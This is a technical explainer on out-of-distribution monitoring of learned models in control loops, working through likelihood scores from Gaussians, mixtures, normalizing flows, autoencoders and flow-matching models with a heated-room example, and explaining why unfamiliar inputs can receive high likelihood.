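# Monitoring deployed learned models with out-of-distribution likelihood scores

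## What does the monitor watch, and what counts as a failure?

Out-of-distribution monitoring checks a machine-learning model while it is in use. The model has learned from a fixed dataset, and its accuracy depends on how closely new data resemble that dataset. A monitor runs beside the model, scores each new observation, with higher scores for less familiar ones, and raises an alarm when the scores get too high. Monitoring is most needed when a model helps control a physical system, such as a robot, a drone or a building's cooling plant, because a wrong prediction there leads to a wrong action.

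### The control loop

In a controlled system, sensors measure the system's state, a model predicts the effect of each available action, and a controller picks one. The system then moves to a new state, and the cycle repeats. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) divides this cycle into sensing, understanding, deciding and acting.

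Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, ran such a loop in two real facilities, a university campus and a mixed-use commercial building. Every five minutes their program read 50 sensor measurements and chose values for 12 actions, such as temperature settings and which equipment to switch on. It generated about 100,000 candidate actions, predicted the energy use of each along with 24 quantities that had to stay within bounds, discarded the candidates predicted to breach a bound, and chose among the rest. Compared with the existing rule-based controllers, it reduced energy use by about 9% on the campus and 13% in the commercial building. This evidence comes from two live field experiments, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) classes it, and not from a broad rollout. Luo and colleagues state that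 the program keeps within the bounds if the prediction model is correct, and that condition is the important detail for monitoring.

### A heating system in normal operation

A much smaller loop has the same parts and allows the sums to be done by hand. Let x be the difference between a room's temperature and its target, in degrees, and let u be the heater's departure from its usual setting, so that a negative u means less heat. One time step later the difference is

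x' = 0.9x + 0.5u + noise,

where the noise is normally distributed and independent from step to step, with mean zero and standard deviation 0.1. A learned dynamics model, which predicts the next state from the current state and action, has only two numbers to learn here, 0.9 and 0.5. Assume that it has them right. The controller sets u = -x, and substitution gives

x' = 0.9x - 0.5x + noise = 0.4x + noise.

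A deviation of one degree therefore shrinks on average to 0.4 degrees after one step and 0.16 after two. The noise keeps the room from settling exactly on target. Once the loop has run for a while, the variance v of x stays constant. Each step multiplies the variance by 0.4² = 0.16, and the noise adds 0.1² = 0.01, so v = 0.16v + 0.01 and v = 0.01/0.84 = 0.0119. The standard deviation of x is the square root, 0.109.

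Since x averages zero, v is also the mean of x². This mean squared error is the control cost, which measures how badly the controlled system performs. With the heater left at its usual setting (u = 0), the same calculation gives 0.01/0.19 = 0.0526, so the controller reduces the control cost by more than three quarters.

### Errors that return as inputs

Engineers call this closed-loop operation, meaning that the model's outputs change the system and therefore the model's later inputs. If one heater command is off by 0.2, the next three temperatures are off by 0.1, 0.04 and 0.016, and the error shrinks toward zero.

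Other loops amplify their errors. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) studied programs that learn to copy an expert's actions from recordings. A program that errs with probability ε in the situations the expert met can make as many as T²ε mistakes, in expectation, over T steps of its own operation. With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, this worst-case bound is ten mistakes, compared with an expected 0.1 if the inputs kept coming from the expert's recordings. After its first mistake, the program may meet situations that no recording contains, where its training doesn't ensure a low error rate. Ross and colleagues propose running the program, having the expert label the states it reaches, and retraining it. Under suitable conditions, this reduces the growth in mistakes to roughly linear in T.

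The worst case is worse for continuous actions, such as heater power or a steering angle. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, constructed problems in which the error in operation grows exponentially with the number of steps, even though the system is stable, meaning that disturbances fade quickly on their own. The result holds for smooth, deterministic imitators. In a simulation of one such system, sending no commands eventually did better than every learned controller. Controllers that commit to several actions at a time did better than plain imitation, and the proof does not apply when the demonstrations are spread widely enough. These results show that a small test error and a stable system do not together guarantee small errors in operation, though they do not predict that errors will grow this way in a given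 heating loop.

### Density, likelihood and "in-distribution"

A probability density p(x) describes which values of a continuous quantity are common. The area under its curve between two values is the probability of landing between them. The density is not a probability and can exceed 1. For the heated room, it is about 3.66 per degree at x = 0, so the temperature is within a hundredth of a degree of target about 7% of the time. In the monitoring literature, the likelihood of an observation is the density that a probability model assigns to it. Statisticians usually use the word for the same number treated as a function of the model's parameters, with the observation fixed. A likelihood score is the negative logarithm of that density under a model of normal operation, so a higher score means a less familiar observation.

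Data are in-distribution if they resemble the data on which the model was trained, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if they do not. This definition is loose, and Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022) acknowledge in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* that there is no generally accepted precise one. They distinguish a distribution shift, in which deployment data as a whole come from a different distribution than the training data, from doubt about an individual prediction. Such doubt can be justified even without a shift, because a finite training set may contain almost no examples of a rare but normal input.

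Hodge and colleagues add another boundary, the operational design domain, which is the set of conditions the designers specified for the system. In their example of a traffic-sign detector for the European market, a Chinese sign is outside the domain, while a rare European sign is inside it even though the detector may never have learned that sign from the few images available. A monitor fitted to the training data measures distance from that data, so it reflects the specification only as far as the data cover it.

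Training data also reflect how the controller that produced them behaved. The historical records of Luo and colleagues came from a rule-based controller that seldom varied many of its settings. Models fitted to those records often ignored the actions entirely and still predicted well on them. That accuracy was of little use once the program had to choose actions by their predicted effects. Corso, Karamadian and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Assessment of the Reliability of Machine Learning Systems*, similarly found that accuracy on familiar data, robustness to shift and the ability to flag OOD inputs were largely independent of one another across more than 500 image classifiers.

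### Unfamiliar inputs, corrupted sensors and changed dynamics

Here x is the system's true state, y is the sensor's reading of it, u is the action taken, and x' is the next state. Three distributions describe normal operation, and any of them can change: p(x, u), how often each state and action occur together; p(y | x), what the sensor reads in a given state; and p(x' | x, u), how the system responds to an action.

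Inputs are unfamiliar when their distribution, p(x, u), changes. This is usually called covariate shift if the relation between input and output stays the same. For example, a cooling plant may have to run during a heat wave, or with more people in the building than on any recorded day. The physics of the plant hasn't changed, and the model may still be accurate, but few data support its predictions under these conditions.

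When a sensor is corrupted, p(y | x) changes. Luo and colleagues saw this directly. When only one chiller runs, the water leaving it should be nearly the same temperature as the water in the common pipe it feeds, but the two sensors disagreed, and a recalibration made the readings jump. Such errors tend to persist. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a smudge on a robot's camera lens, which causes the same systematic error in a whole series of readings. Most earlier benchmarks had instead added fresh random noise at each step.

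A dynamics shift is a change in p(x' | x, u), so the same action in the same state has a different effect. For example, mineral scale, dirt and corrosion reduce a chiller's capacity over months to years, and cleaning restores its efficiency at once. Sinha and colleagues describe a delivery drone whose actuators slowly degrade, making the predictions of its learned dynamics model dangerously inaccurate. During such a shift, each state and each command may still look ordinary.

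Nasvytis and colleagues call a disturbance "sensory" if it alters observations but not the dynamics, and "semantic" if it alters the dynamics. *DEEDEE* (2025), a later work on detection, keeps this distinction. Hodge and colleagues count both sensor faults and unexpected weather among the causes of covariate shift. Separating these causes helps the person who has to respond, since retraining a model on readings from a broken thermometer would only build the fault into the model. *Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring with Martingales* (2024) proposes one monitor on a system's inputs and another on its outputs. Unrepresentative training data should disturb both, while a degraded sensor should disturb only the inputs. The pattern may be less clear in a tight control loop, because a controller that acts on a false temperature reading soon changes the actual temperature.

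### Odd inputs, lasting shifts and failures

An alarm can answer three questions that are easy to run together.

The monitor rejects an input when that single reading is so unlike the training data that the prediction for that step should not be trusted. The decision has to be immediate, and it implies nothing about the next reading.

Detecting a lasting shift means judging whether the source of the readings has changed. Ten mildly unusual readings in a row can be strong evidence of a shift even when none of them alone would justify an alarm, so Nasvytis and colleagues criticise detectors that judge every step separately. But successive readings in a loop are not independent, so the evidence has to be added up carefully. In the heating system, the correlation between one deviation and the next is 0.4 even when everything works. Sinha and colleagues give the example of a car that drives through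 one kind of weather on a given trip, although its training images came shuffled from many trips. A run of similar inputs is then partly due to their coming from the same trip.

Predicting a failure requires considering the whole system and its purpose. Sinha and colleagues observe that a drone is less likely to crash if it fails to detect an unfamiliar species of bird in the distance than if it fails to detect a nearby tree. In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested a towel-folding robot with a crumpled towel and a stray spatula beside it, neither of which appeared in its training data. The robot typically failed, but it could succeed. Their robots can also fail in familiar surroundings, because they sample actions at random from a learned distribution and a poor sample can spoil the task. Xu and colleagues still treat failure detection as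 a form of OOD detection, because the training demonstrations are all successes. This is a reasonable assumption for demonstration data, but it isn't guaranteed to hold.

### Why detectors learn from normal operation

A catastrophic failure here means that the system breaches a safety limit or loses control and cannot recover by itself. A burst pipe would count, but a room left cold for an hour would only be poor performance. The obvious way to detect approaching failures would be to collect examples of them and train a classifier to tell them from normal runs.

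There are usually too few examples of failure to train a classifier. Sinha and colleagues note that reliability requirements make system failures extremely rare, even where learned components often err. In the heating loop, a deviation of a full degree lies more than nine standard deviations from the target, so no log of normal operation that anyone could store would contain one. Some robots can feasibly be made to fail on purpose. Xu and colleagues cite a project that needed roughly 2,000 trajectories, about two hours of operation, to train a failure classifier. But few owners of a chiller plant would agree to have failures deliberately produced in it.

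Failures also vary too much for a classifier trained on known kinds to be reliable. Xu and colleagues show six kinds from one trained controller on a simple task, placing a square on a peg: the square slips out early or late, the gripper never picks it up, or the square ends up tilted in one of three ways. A classifier trained on five of these may not recognise the sixth. Corso and colleagues sensibly suggest that designers build specific checks for faults they know about and use OOD detection for events they did not foresee.

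There is therefore a case for modelling only normal operation and flagging whatever fits it badly, though failure data can still be useful. *Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception* (2021), a survey, includes a family of monitors that learn from past successes and failures. Hodge and colleagues report that detectors trained on labelled examples of both tend to outperform the rest, provided that the labels are complete and accurate. Training only on normal data requires that the data be clean. If a sensor was already drifting while the "normal" log was being recorded, the monitor will learn to treat that drift as normal.

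### Measuring a detector

A detector raises an alarm when its score crosses a threshold. The true positive rate is the share of abnormal cases that raise an alarm, and the false positive rate is the share of normal cases that do. Lowering the threshold never reduces either rate, so neither rate is very informative without the other. Hodge and colleagues therefore want safety requirements to state a false positive rate at a given true positive rate, rather than just ask for "a robust OOD detector".

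AUROC compares detectors without fixing a threshold. It is the area under the curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold varies. It equals the probability that a random abnormal case scores above a random normal one, with ties counted as half. Suppose three normal readings score 1, 2 and 4, and two abnormal ones score 3 and 5. The abnormal reading scores higher in five of the six normal-abnormal pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

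AUROC is convenient, but it averages over thresholds that no operator would accept. At a false positive rate of 1%, a system that takes a reading every five minutes, or 288 a day, would raise about three false alarms daily. AUROC also ignores time. A detector may separate normal from abnormal readings well over a whole rollout (one complete run of a controlled system) and still respond too late to help. *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection* (2021), a set of benchmarks in which disturbances begin at random moments, therefore adds the false alarm rate and the detection delay, the time between the start of a shift and the alarm.

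## How is a likelihood score computed?

Likelihood scores differ mainly in the probability model used to compute them. The simplest models need a few sums per reading but can represent only simple distributions. The most flexible models can need hundreds of neural-network evaluations for one exact score, which may be too slow for a monitor that has to finish before the controller's next action.

### One Gaussian

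The simplest density model is a normal distribution, or Gaussian, whose mean μ and standard deviation σ come straight from the data. Its likelihood score is

-log p(x) = (x - μ)²/(2σ²) + log σ + ½ log 2π.

With natural logarithms, the score is in nats, and each extra nat means the density is about 2.72 times lower. Only the first term depends on the reading. The other two set the minimum score, which changes with the unit of measurement. Recording the room in Fahrenheit instead of Celsius would raise every score by log 1.8, or 0.59 nats, although no reading would be any less normal. Subtracting the minimum removes this dependence, so the heating scores that follow are given as the amount above the minimum.

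For the heated room, μ = 0 and σ² = 0.0119, so the state x = 0.5 scores 0.5²/(2 × 0.0119) = 10.5 nats. The density there is about 1/36,000 of the density at the target, and in normal operation a deviation at least that large occurs about once in 220,000 steps.

With D quantities instead of one, a covariance matrix Σ takes the place of σ², and the score above its minimum becomes

½ (x - μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x - μ).

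Without the ½, this is the squared Mahalanobis distance, which measures distance from the mean in standard deviations and allows for correlations. For two successive room temperatures with a correlation of 0.4, the pair (0.2, 0.2) scores 2.4 nats and the pair (0.2, -0.2) scores 5.6, although all four readings are equally far from target. The second pair scores higher because a warm room usually stays slightly warm for a step and less often swings to the other side.

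Scoring with a Gaussian takes little computation even with many sensors. A Gaussian for D = 50 measurements, the number in the cooling plants that Luo and colleagues controlled, has 50 means and 1,275 variances and covariances. The monitor inverts the covariance matrix once, and each score then takes roughly D² = 2,500 multiplications. The scale of the scores depends on D, so an alarm threshold chosen for one sensor would be useless for 50. If the readings are Gaussian, the squared Mahalanobis distance averages D, so an ordinary reading from 50 sensors scores about 25 nats above the minimum.

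### A mixture of Gaussians

A single Gaussian fits badly when a system has several normal ways of running. Suppose a cooling plant draws about 100 kilowatts with one chiller on and about 200 with two, and spends half its time in each mode. Its readings have a standard deviation of 10 kilowatts in each mode. A Gaussian fitted to all the readings peaks at 150 kilowatts, so it gives the lowest score, meaning the most normal, to a reading that the plant almost never produces.

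A Gaussian mixture adds up K Gaussians, each with its own mean, covariance and weight:

p(x) = w₁ N(x; μ₁, Σ₁) + ... + w_K N(x; μ_K, Σ_K),

where the weights sum to one. The score is the negative logarithm of the whole sum, at about K times the cost of a single Gaussian. With one component for each mode of the plant, 150 kilowatts scores 11.8 nats above the minimum. The standard fitting procedure, expectation-maximisation, alternates between assigning readings to components and re-estimating the components, and someone has to choose K beforehand.

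One of the comparison methods Xu and colleagues include is closely related to the mixture. It compresses each observation, groups the training data into 64 clusters, and scores a new observation by its distance to the nearest cluster centre. This is roughly the score of a mixture whose components all have the same weight and the same round shape. Mixtures become hard to fit as the number of dimensions grows, because each component needs enough data to estimate its own covariance matrix.

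### Normalizing flows

A normalizing flow replaces the list of components with one invertible function. The function T turns standard Gaussian noise z into data, and its inverse turns an observation back into noise. The density then follows from the change-of-variables formula, which Cramer (2024), in *Least Squares and Marginal Log-Likelihood Model Predictive Control using Normalizing Flows*, writes as

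p(x) = φ(T⁻¹(x)) |det J(x)|.

Here φ is the standard Gaussian density and J is the matrix of derivatives of T⁻¹. The determinant of J measures how much T⁻¹ stretches or shrinks a small volume around x. In the heated-room example, T⁻¹ is z = x/0.109, which stretches every interval 9.17-fold. The standard Gaussian density at zero is 0.399, and multiplying it by 9.17 gives the same 3.66 per degree as before.

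After taking logarithms, the score is half the squared length of z minus the logarithm of the determinant, plus a constant. *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (2026) calls the determinant term the volume term and distinguishes flows in which it is fixed from flows in which it varies with the input. A fixed volume term is enough for the heated room, but a plant with two modes needs one that varies.

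Computing the determinant of a general D × D matrix takes on the order of D³ operations, and training repeats this at every iteration. Cramer avoids this computation by using RealNVP, a popular design built from simple layers. Each layer leaves some of the inputs unchanged and uses them to compute a scale and a shift for the others. The matrix of derivatives is then triangular, so its determinant is the product of the D entries on its diagonal. This structure limits the transformations a single layer can represent, so a useful flow stacks many layers.

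### Variational autoencoders

A variational autoencoder gives up invertibility, and with it the exact likelihood. Its decoder, a neural network, describes how observations arise from a hidden variable z that usually has far fewer dimensions than x. The density of an observation is an average over every possible hidden value,

p(x) = ∫ p(x | z) p(z) dz,

and for a neural decoder nobody can compute this integral exactly. A second network, the encoder, therefore supplies a distribution q(z | x) over the hidden values that could have produced x. This gives a lower bound on the log-likelihood:

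log p(x) ≥ E_q[log p(x | z)] - KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z)).

The first term of the bound is high when the decoder can reproduce the observation from the encoder's hidden values. The second is a Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much the encoder's distribution over hidden values differs from the one assumed in advance. The score is the negative of the bound. Computing it takes one pass through the encoder and one or more through the decoder. Apart from sampling error, it is never lower than the exact score.

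The gap between the bound and the true log-likelihood depends on how well the encoder works for the particular input. In the heating loop, the previous temperature can serve as the hidden variable. A poor encoder might ignore the current reading and always return the ordinary spread of room temperatures. The bound would then be off by only 0.008 nats at x = 0, but by 2 nats at x = 0.5, which would raise the score from 10.5 to 12.5. An encoder is likely to be least accurate on inputs unlike its training data. The resulting error raises the score, which may help detection, but the score then reflects poor encoding as well as low density.

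An autoencoder can also serve as a first stage. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (Huang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses one only to compress the features of each camera image to 2,048 numbers, and computes the score with a separate model.

### Diffusion and flow-matching models

Diffusion and flow-matching models turn noise into data gradually. To train a flow-matching model, a program repeatedly draws a data point x, a noise sample z and a time t between 0 and 1. It picks the point a fraction t of the way along the straight line from z to x, and trains a network to predict the direction x - z from that point and t. The trained network defines a velocity v at every point and time. Following the velocities from t = 0 to t = 1 carries noise to data, and following them backwards carries an observation to noise. Diffusion models learn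 to remove noise, but they also have a deterministic version of this kind, as Jagwani, Thorp and colleagues (2026) explain in *StAD*.

The exact log-likelihood, as *Carré du champ flow matching* (2025) gives it, is

log p(x) = log φ(z) - ∫₀¹ ∇·v dt,

where the integral follows the path between z and x. The divergence ∇·v is the rate at which the velocities spread neighbouring points apart. Added up along the path, it does the work of the determinant in a normalizing flow.

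Most of the computation goes into this integral. The divergence is a sum of D derivatives, and according to Jagwani and colleagues, calculating it exactly takes computation on the order of D². In the robot tests of Xu and colleagues, an observation has between 274 and 6,732 numbers. The solver must also recompute the divergence at every step along the path, and *Joint Distillation for Fast Likelihood Evaluation and Sampling in Flow-based Models* (2025) reports hundreds of network evaluations for one likelihood.

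The Hutchinson estimator reduces the computation per step to the order of D. It multiplies the derivative matrix J on both sides by a random vector n, often with entries of 1 or -1. The result, nᵀJn, equals the divergence on average, but a single draw can be far off. For a 2 × 2 matrix with 1 and 2 on the diagonal and 3 elsewhere, the true value is 3, but the estimator returns either 9 or -3. Jagwani and colleagues instead train a small additional network to predict the divergence, and report that this computes likelihoods faster and with less noise than Hutchinson's estimator on image data. For training robots by trial and error, *Flow Policy Gradients for Robot Control* (2026) describes the integration as computationally prohibitive and avoids explicit likelihoods.

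According to *A Unified Measure-Theoretic View of Diffusion, Score-Based, and Flow Matching Generative Models* (2026), the "exact" formula is typically only approximate in practice for diffusion models, because both the learned model and the numerical solution contain errors.

### logpZO: scoring the noise

Xu and colleagues avoid the divergence altogether. Their score, logpZO, maps an observation O to its noise value Z with the flow and takes the squared norm,

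score = ‖Z‖².

For Gaussian noise Z, log p(Z) equals -½‖Z‖² plus a constant, so a noise value with a large norm is improbable. Computing the score took 0.03 to 0.04 seconds per time step on a graphics processor in two simulated robot tasks.

logpZO omits the volume term that the exact likelihood includes. In the heated room, this doesn't affect how readings compare, because the term is the same for all of them. The state x = 0.5 maps to Z = 4.58, whose square is 21, twice the 10.5 nats from the Gaussian.

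Omitting the volume term causes a serious error in the two-mode cooling plant. A one-dimensional flow keeps readings in order, so the middle of the data maps to the middle of the noise. The reading of 150 kilowatts is exactly halfway, so it maps to Z = 0 and gets the lowest possible score. An ordinary reading of 100 kilowatts maps to -0.67 and scores 0.45. The exact likelihood ranks the two correctly only because the volume term is so different at 150, where the inverse flow squeezes a wide range of readings that almost never occur into a tiny interval of noise.

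Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026) argue in *The Signal in the Noise* that ignoring the divergence is an advantage, because unfamiliar inputs map to atypical noise whatever the divergence, whereas their likelihood can be misleadingly high. The plant example shows that this can't hold for every single reading, since a flow preserves the probability of a region but may place an improbable region in the centre of the noise. Their method, however, tests more than the norm. A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels maps to 3,072 noise values. If all of them equalled 1, the squared norm would be 3,072, exactly the average for Gaussian noise, although no random sample looks like that. Bomatter and colleagues therefore test whether the values follow a normal distribution and whether they are correlated with one another. These tests add little computation to running the flow, but they need many noise values per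 observation, and a single thermometer supplies only one.

How the flow computes Z also matters. The main text of Xu and colleagues integrates the velocities all the way from data to noise, while their appendix takes a single step,

Z = O + f(O, 0),

where f is the network's velocity from data towards noise and 0 marks the data end of the path. These are different scores. At the data end, the training target is a random noise sample minus O, and the noise is independent of O. A network trained on squared error learns the average target, which is -O because the noise averages zero. With perfect training, the one-step estimate would therefore be O - O = 0 for every familiar observation. Any other value reflects the network's error and not the density of the data. In the heated room, the ideal one-step score at x = 0.5 would be 0 instead of 21.

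Network errors may still be larger on unfamiliar inputs, so the one-step score can be a useful detector even though it isn't a likelihood. *Flow-based Policy Adaptation without Policy Updates* (Sun, Ji and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence. It applies the same kind of single step to the actions that a robot's controller proposes. In a check that used only this score to guide a search for better actions, success rose on all three simulated tasks.

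Huang and colleagues also take one step, but they use a Runge-Kutta solver that evaluates the network four times along the path. With a perfect network, this method would give Z = 2.78x in the heated room, compared with 9.17x from full integration. The squared norm at x = 0.5 would then be 1.9 instead of 21. The order of the scores stays the same in this one-dimensional case, but it may change when there are several quantities with different spreads.

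### Scoring a transition

A learned dynamics model can score how the system responds to an action. Suppose it predicts the next state as a Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ, both of which may depend on the current state x and the action u. The transition score is then

-log p(x' | x, u) = log σ + (x' - μ)²/(2σ²),

plus a constant. It takes one evaluation of the dynamics model and a few sums. For several independent quantities, the scores add up.

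As σ grows, the error term shrinks and the log σ term rises. A prediction error of 0.4 contributes 8 nats when σ = 0.1 but only 0.5 nats when σ = 0.4. The log σ term is 1.4 nats higher at σ = 0.4 than at σ = 0.1, which brings the total to 1.9 nats, compared with 8. A model that predicts a wide spread in unfamiliar states will therefore produce low transition scores there even when its predictions are poor. A single fixed σ can also be wrong, since Cramer notes that the noise in fermentation varies with the concentration of cells.

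The Gaussian shape is another assumption. If a gripped object will either stay put or slip, the Gaussian's mean lies between the two outcomes and matches neither. Cramer replaces the Gaussian with a normalizing flow that takes the current state and control as extra inputs and gives a density for the change in state. Huang and colleagues build a transition version of logpZO. Their flow takes four past images and the next four commanded actions as inputs, and maps the image features observed at the end of those actions to noise. The score is the squared norm of that noise. They caution that the score may be weaker if the past images are already abnormal, because the outcome is measured relative to that history.

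### What an ensemble adds

An ensemble is a set of models trained on the same data, typically from different random starting points. If each member predicts a Gaussian, the variance of the combined prediction is the average of the members' σ² plus the variance of their means. The first term is noise in the system, which more data can't remove. The second is disagreement between the models, which should shrink with more data of the right kind.

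Suppose the room starts three degrees above target, far outside the range of the logged data, and two models predict next states of 0.9 and 1.5, each with σ = 0.1. The noise contributes a variance of 0.01 and the disagreement between the models contributes 0.09, so the combined standard deviation is 0.32. A monitor can compute the disagreement before the controller acts, but it can compute a transition score only after observing the next state.

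*Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (Römer, Seeliger and colleagues, 2026) defines model uncertainty for predictive distributions of any shape. It is the entropy of the ensemble's averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the ensemble members' predictions, where entropy is the expected negative log-likelihood. For flow-matching models, the paper derives an approximate upper bound on this uncertainty from the squared differences between the members' velocities. Calculating the bound avoids computing a divergence but requires running several networks.

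Disagreement can't replace the transition score. If every ensemble member learned the room's behaviour while the heater worked properly, all of them will keep making the same prediction after it weakens, and their disagreement will stay near zero while their errors grow. Huang and colleagues made a related comparison using a single model. A monitor that scored the spread of 16 sampled predictions detected 4.1% of failures through the wrist camera, with no false alarms in successful runs. Scoring the observed outcome with the same model detected 95.6%, with false alarms in 2.5% of successful runs. Because the samples came from one model and not an ensemble, the result is only weak evidence about ensemble disagreement, but it shows how much detection can depend on including the outcome.

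### Two transitions in the heated room

The state-density and transition scores can now be compared on the same events. With the controller running, the predicted next state is 0.4x and σ is 0.1, so the transition score exceeds its minimum by (x' - 0.4x)²/0.02.

| Current state | Predicted next state | Observed next state | State-density score of current state | Transition score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
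| 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 10.5 nats | 0.125 nats |
| 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.42 | 0.1 nats | 8 nats |

In the first case, the room is far from its usual temperature, perhaps because someone left a window open on a hot day and has since closed it. The room still cools almost exactly as the model predicts. A state-density monitor would raise an alarm at any threshold below 10.5 nats, while a transition monitor would detect nothing unusual.

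In the second case, the room starts from an ordinary state and ends 0.4 degrees above the prediction, an error of four standard deviations. Errors of at least that size occur about once in 16,000 normal steps. A weak heater can't explain the jump, because the command was only -0.05, which changes the temperature by 0.025 degrees when the heater works at full strength. Either something else warmed the room or the sensor reading jumped. The state-density score of the starting point doesn't reveal the error, though the new state, 0.42, scores 7.4 nats one step later.

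## Why can unfamiliar inputs receive a high likelihood?

A likelihood score is useful as an alarm only if unfamiliar inputs get a lower density than familiar ones. Even good density models of images often fail to meet this condition.

### House numbers and a model of photographs

In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained Glow, a normalizing flow for images, on CIFAR-10, which contains small colour photographs of animals and vehicles. They then used the model to score images from SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers. On average, the model gave the SVHN images a higher likelihood than the CIFAR-10 images, including those it was trained on.

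The results are in bits per dimension, which is the negative base-2 logarithm of the likelihood, divided by the number of values in the image. A lower figure means a higher likelihood.

| Model trained on | Test images of the same kind | Unfamiliar images | The unfamiliar images, under a model trained on them |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (animals, vehicles) | 3.464 | 2.389 (SVHN house numbers) | 2.057 |
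| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 2.958 | 1.833 (MNIST handwritten digits) | 1.262 |

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so a difference of 1.075 bits per value comes to about 3,300 bits, or 2,290 nats, for the whole image. The whole range of SVHN scores is shifted, so a few odd house numbers can't explain the difference. *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* cites an AUROC of 0.064 for a Glow model on this pair of datasets, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing.

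Models trained on CelebA (faces) and on ImageNet (a large and varied photograph collection) also gave SVHN the higher likelihood. A variational autoencoder and a model that predicts images pixel by pixel both ranked the two pairs in the table the same way as Glow. However, a Glow model trained on SVHN did not give CIFAR-10 the higher likelihood.

Nalisnick and colleagues ruled out several possible causes. The flow's volume term contributed to SVHN's higher likelihood, but a flow with a constant volume term produced the same ranking. Averaging five separately trained models barely changed the result, and SVHN had the higher likelihood throughout training. Images of a single constant colour had the highest likelihood of all, at 0.589 bits per dimension.

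"Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?" attributes the higher likelihood that models trained on CIFAR-10 give to SVHN to the fact that SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10, with similar average pixel values but less variance. The paper uses an approximation to show that a constant-volume flow should favour such data whatever its parameters. As a check, moving the pixel values of both datasets towards mid-grey raised the likelihood of both.

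The heated room shows the same effect in one dimension. Suppose the building empties for a holiday and the disturbances halve, so the standard deviation of the temperature falls from 0.109 to 0.055 degrees. The average likelihood score, measured above its minimum, then falls from 0.5 to 0.125 nats, so the data score as more normal than before even though they have changed. This change is harmless, but a thermometer stuck at the target temperature, which is a serious fault, would score zero at every step.

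### Simple data and entropy

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, explain the effect with a standard identity. Let p be the model's density and q the density of the incoming data. The expected log-likelihood is the integral of q log p. Adding and subtracting the integral of q log q gives

E_q[log p(x)] = ∫ q log(p/q) dx + ∫ q log q dx = -KL(q ‖ p) - H(q).

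The divergence KL(q ‖ p) measures how far the incoming data differ from the model. The entropy H(q) is low when the data vary little. If the model is perfect and the data are familiar, the divergence is zero and the expected log-likelihood is -H(p). Unfamiliar data therefore get the higher average likelihood whenever

KL(q ‖ p) + H(q) < H(p).

In the empty building, halving the standard deviation reduces the entropy by log 2, or 0.693 nats, while the divergence is only 0.318 nats. The average score therefore falls by the difference, 0.375 nats, from 0.5 to 0.125.

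Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem acknowledge that entropy is hard to estimate for images, but we can make a rough calculation from the table. If each model fitted its own dataset perfectly, the entropy would be 3.464 bits per dimension for CIFAR-10 and 2.057 for SVHN, a difference of 1.407. The divergence of SVHN from the CIFAR-10 model would be 2.389 - 2.057 = 0.332. Subtracting this from the entropy difference leaves the observed gap of 1.075. Real models don't fit perfectly, so the split between entropy and divergence is only an estimate.

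Unfamiliar inputs can have a higher average log-likelihood than familiar ones even if most of them don't score higher. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem use Chebyshev's inequality to bound how often they do. If the log-likelihood of an unfamiliar input exceeds that of a familiar one by μ on average over random pairs, with standard deviation s, then the unfamiliar input has the higher likelihood in at least 1 - s²/μ² of the pairs. When μ is five times s, that is at least 96%.

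Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem themselves discuss a good objection to the entropy account. If house numbers never occur among CIFAR-10 images, a perfect model of CIFAR-10 would give them a density of zero. The divergence would then be infinite, and no difference in entropy could offset it. Since real models give house numbers a high density, poor fit may be part of the cause.

In *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, Le Lan and Dinh (2020) doubt that the two kinds of image are truly separate, because even the slightest Gaussian noise makes both densities positive everywhere. This answers only part of the objection, since with very little noise the divergence between well-separated datasets is finite but still very large. In *Resultant*, a work on detection, Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) still describe the ultimate cause as unresolved.

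### The typical set

Another explanation starts from the fact that the most likely point of a distribution can be very unlike its samples. For a standard Gaussian in 1,000 dimensions, the log density at a point z is -½‖z‖² plus a constant, so the origin is the most likely point. The squared length of a sample averages 1,000, with a standard deviation of about 45, so a typical sample has a log density about 500 nats below the peak, give or take 22.

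Samples almost never come near the origin, because probability depends on volume as well as density. A typical sample lies about 31.6 units away, and the chance of landing within half that distance is less than 1 in 10¹³⁸. Halving the radius of a 1,000-dimensional ball divides its volume by 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹, while the density at the origin is only e⁵⁰⁰, or about 10²¹⁷, times the density at a typical sample.

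The typical set contains the samples whose log density is close to the average log density, -H(p). Le Lan and Dinh use the formal definition, in which the set contains sequences of N independent samples whose mean log density is within a small ε of -H(p). As N grows, nearly all sampled sequences fall in this set.

For Gaussian readings from a cooling plant with only 50 sensors, the score is usually about 25 nats, with a standard deviation of 5, and fewer than one reading in 2,000 scores below 10. If the data logger fails and reports the long-run average for every sensor, the score is zero, so an alarm that responds only to high scores will not sound.

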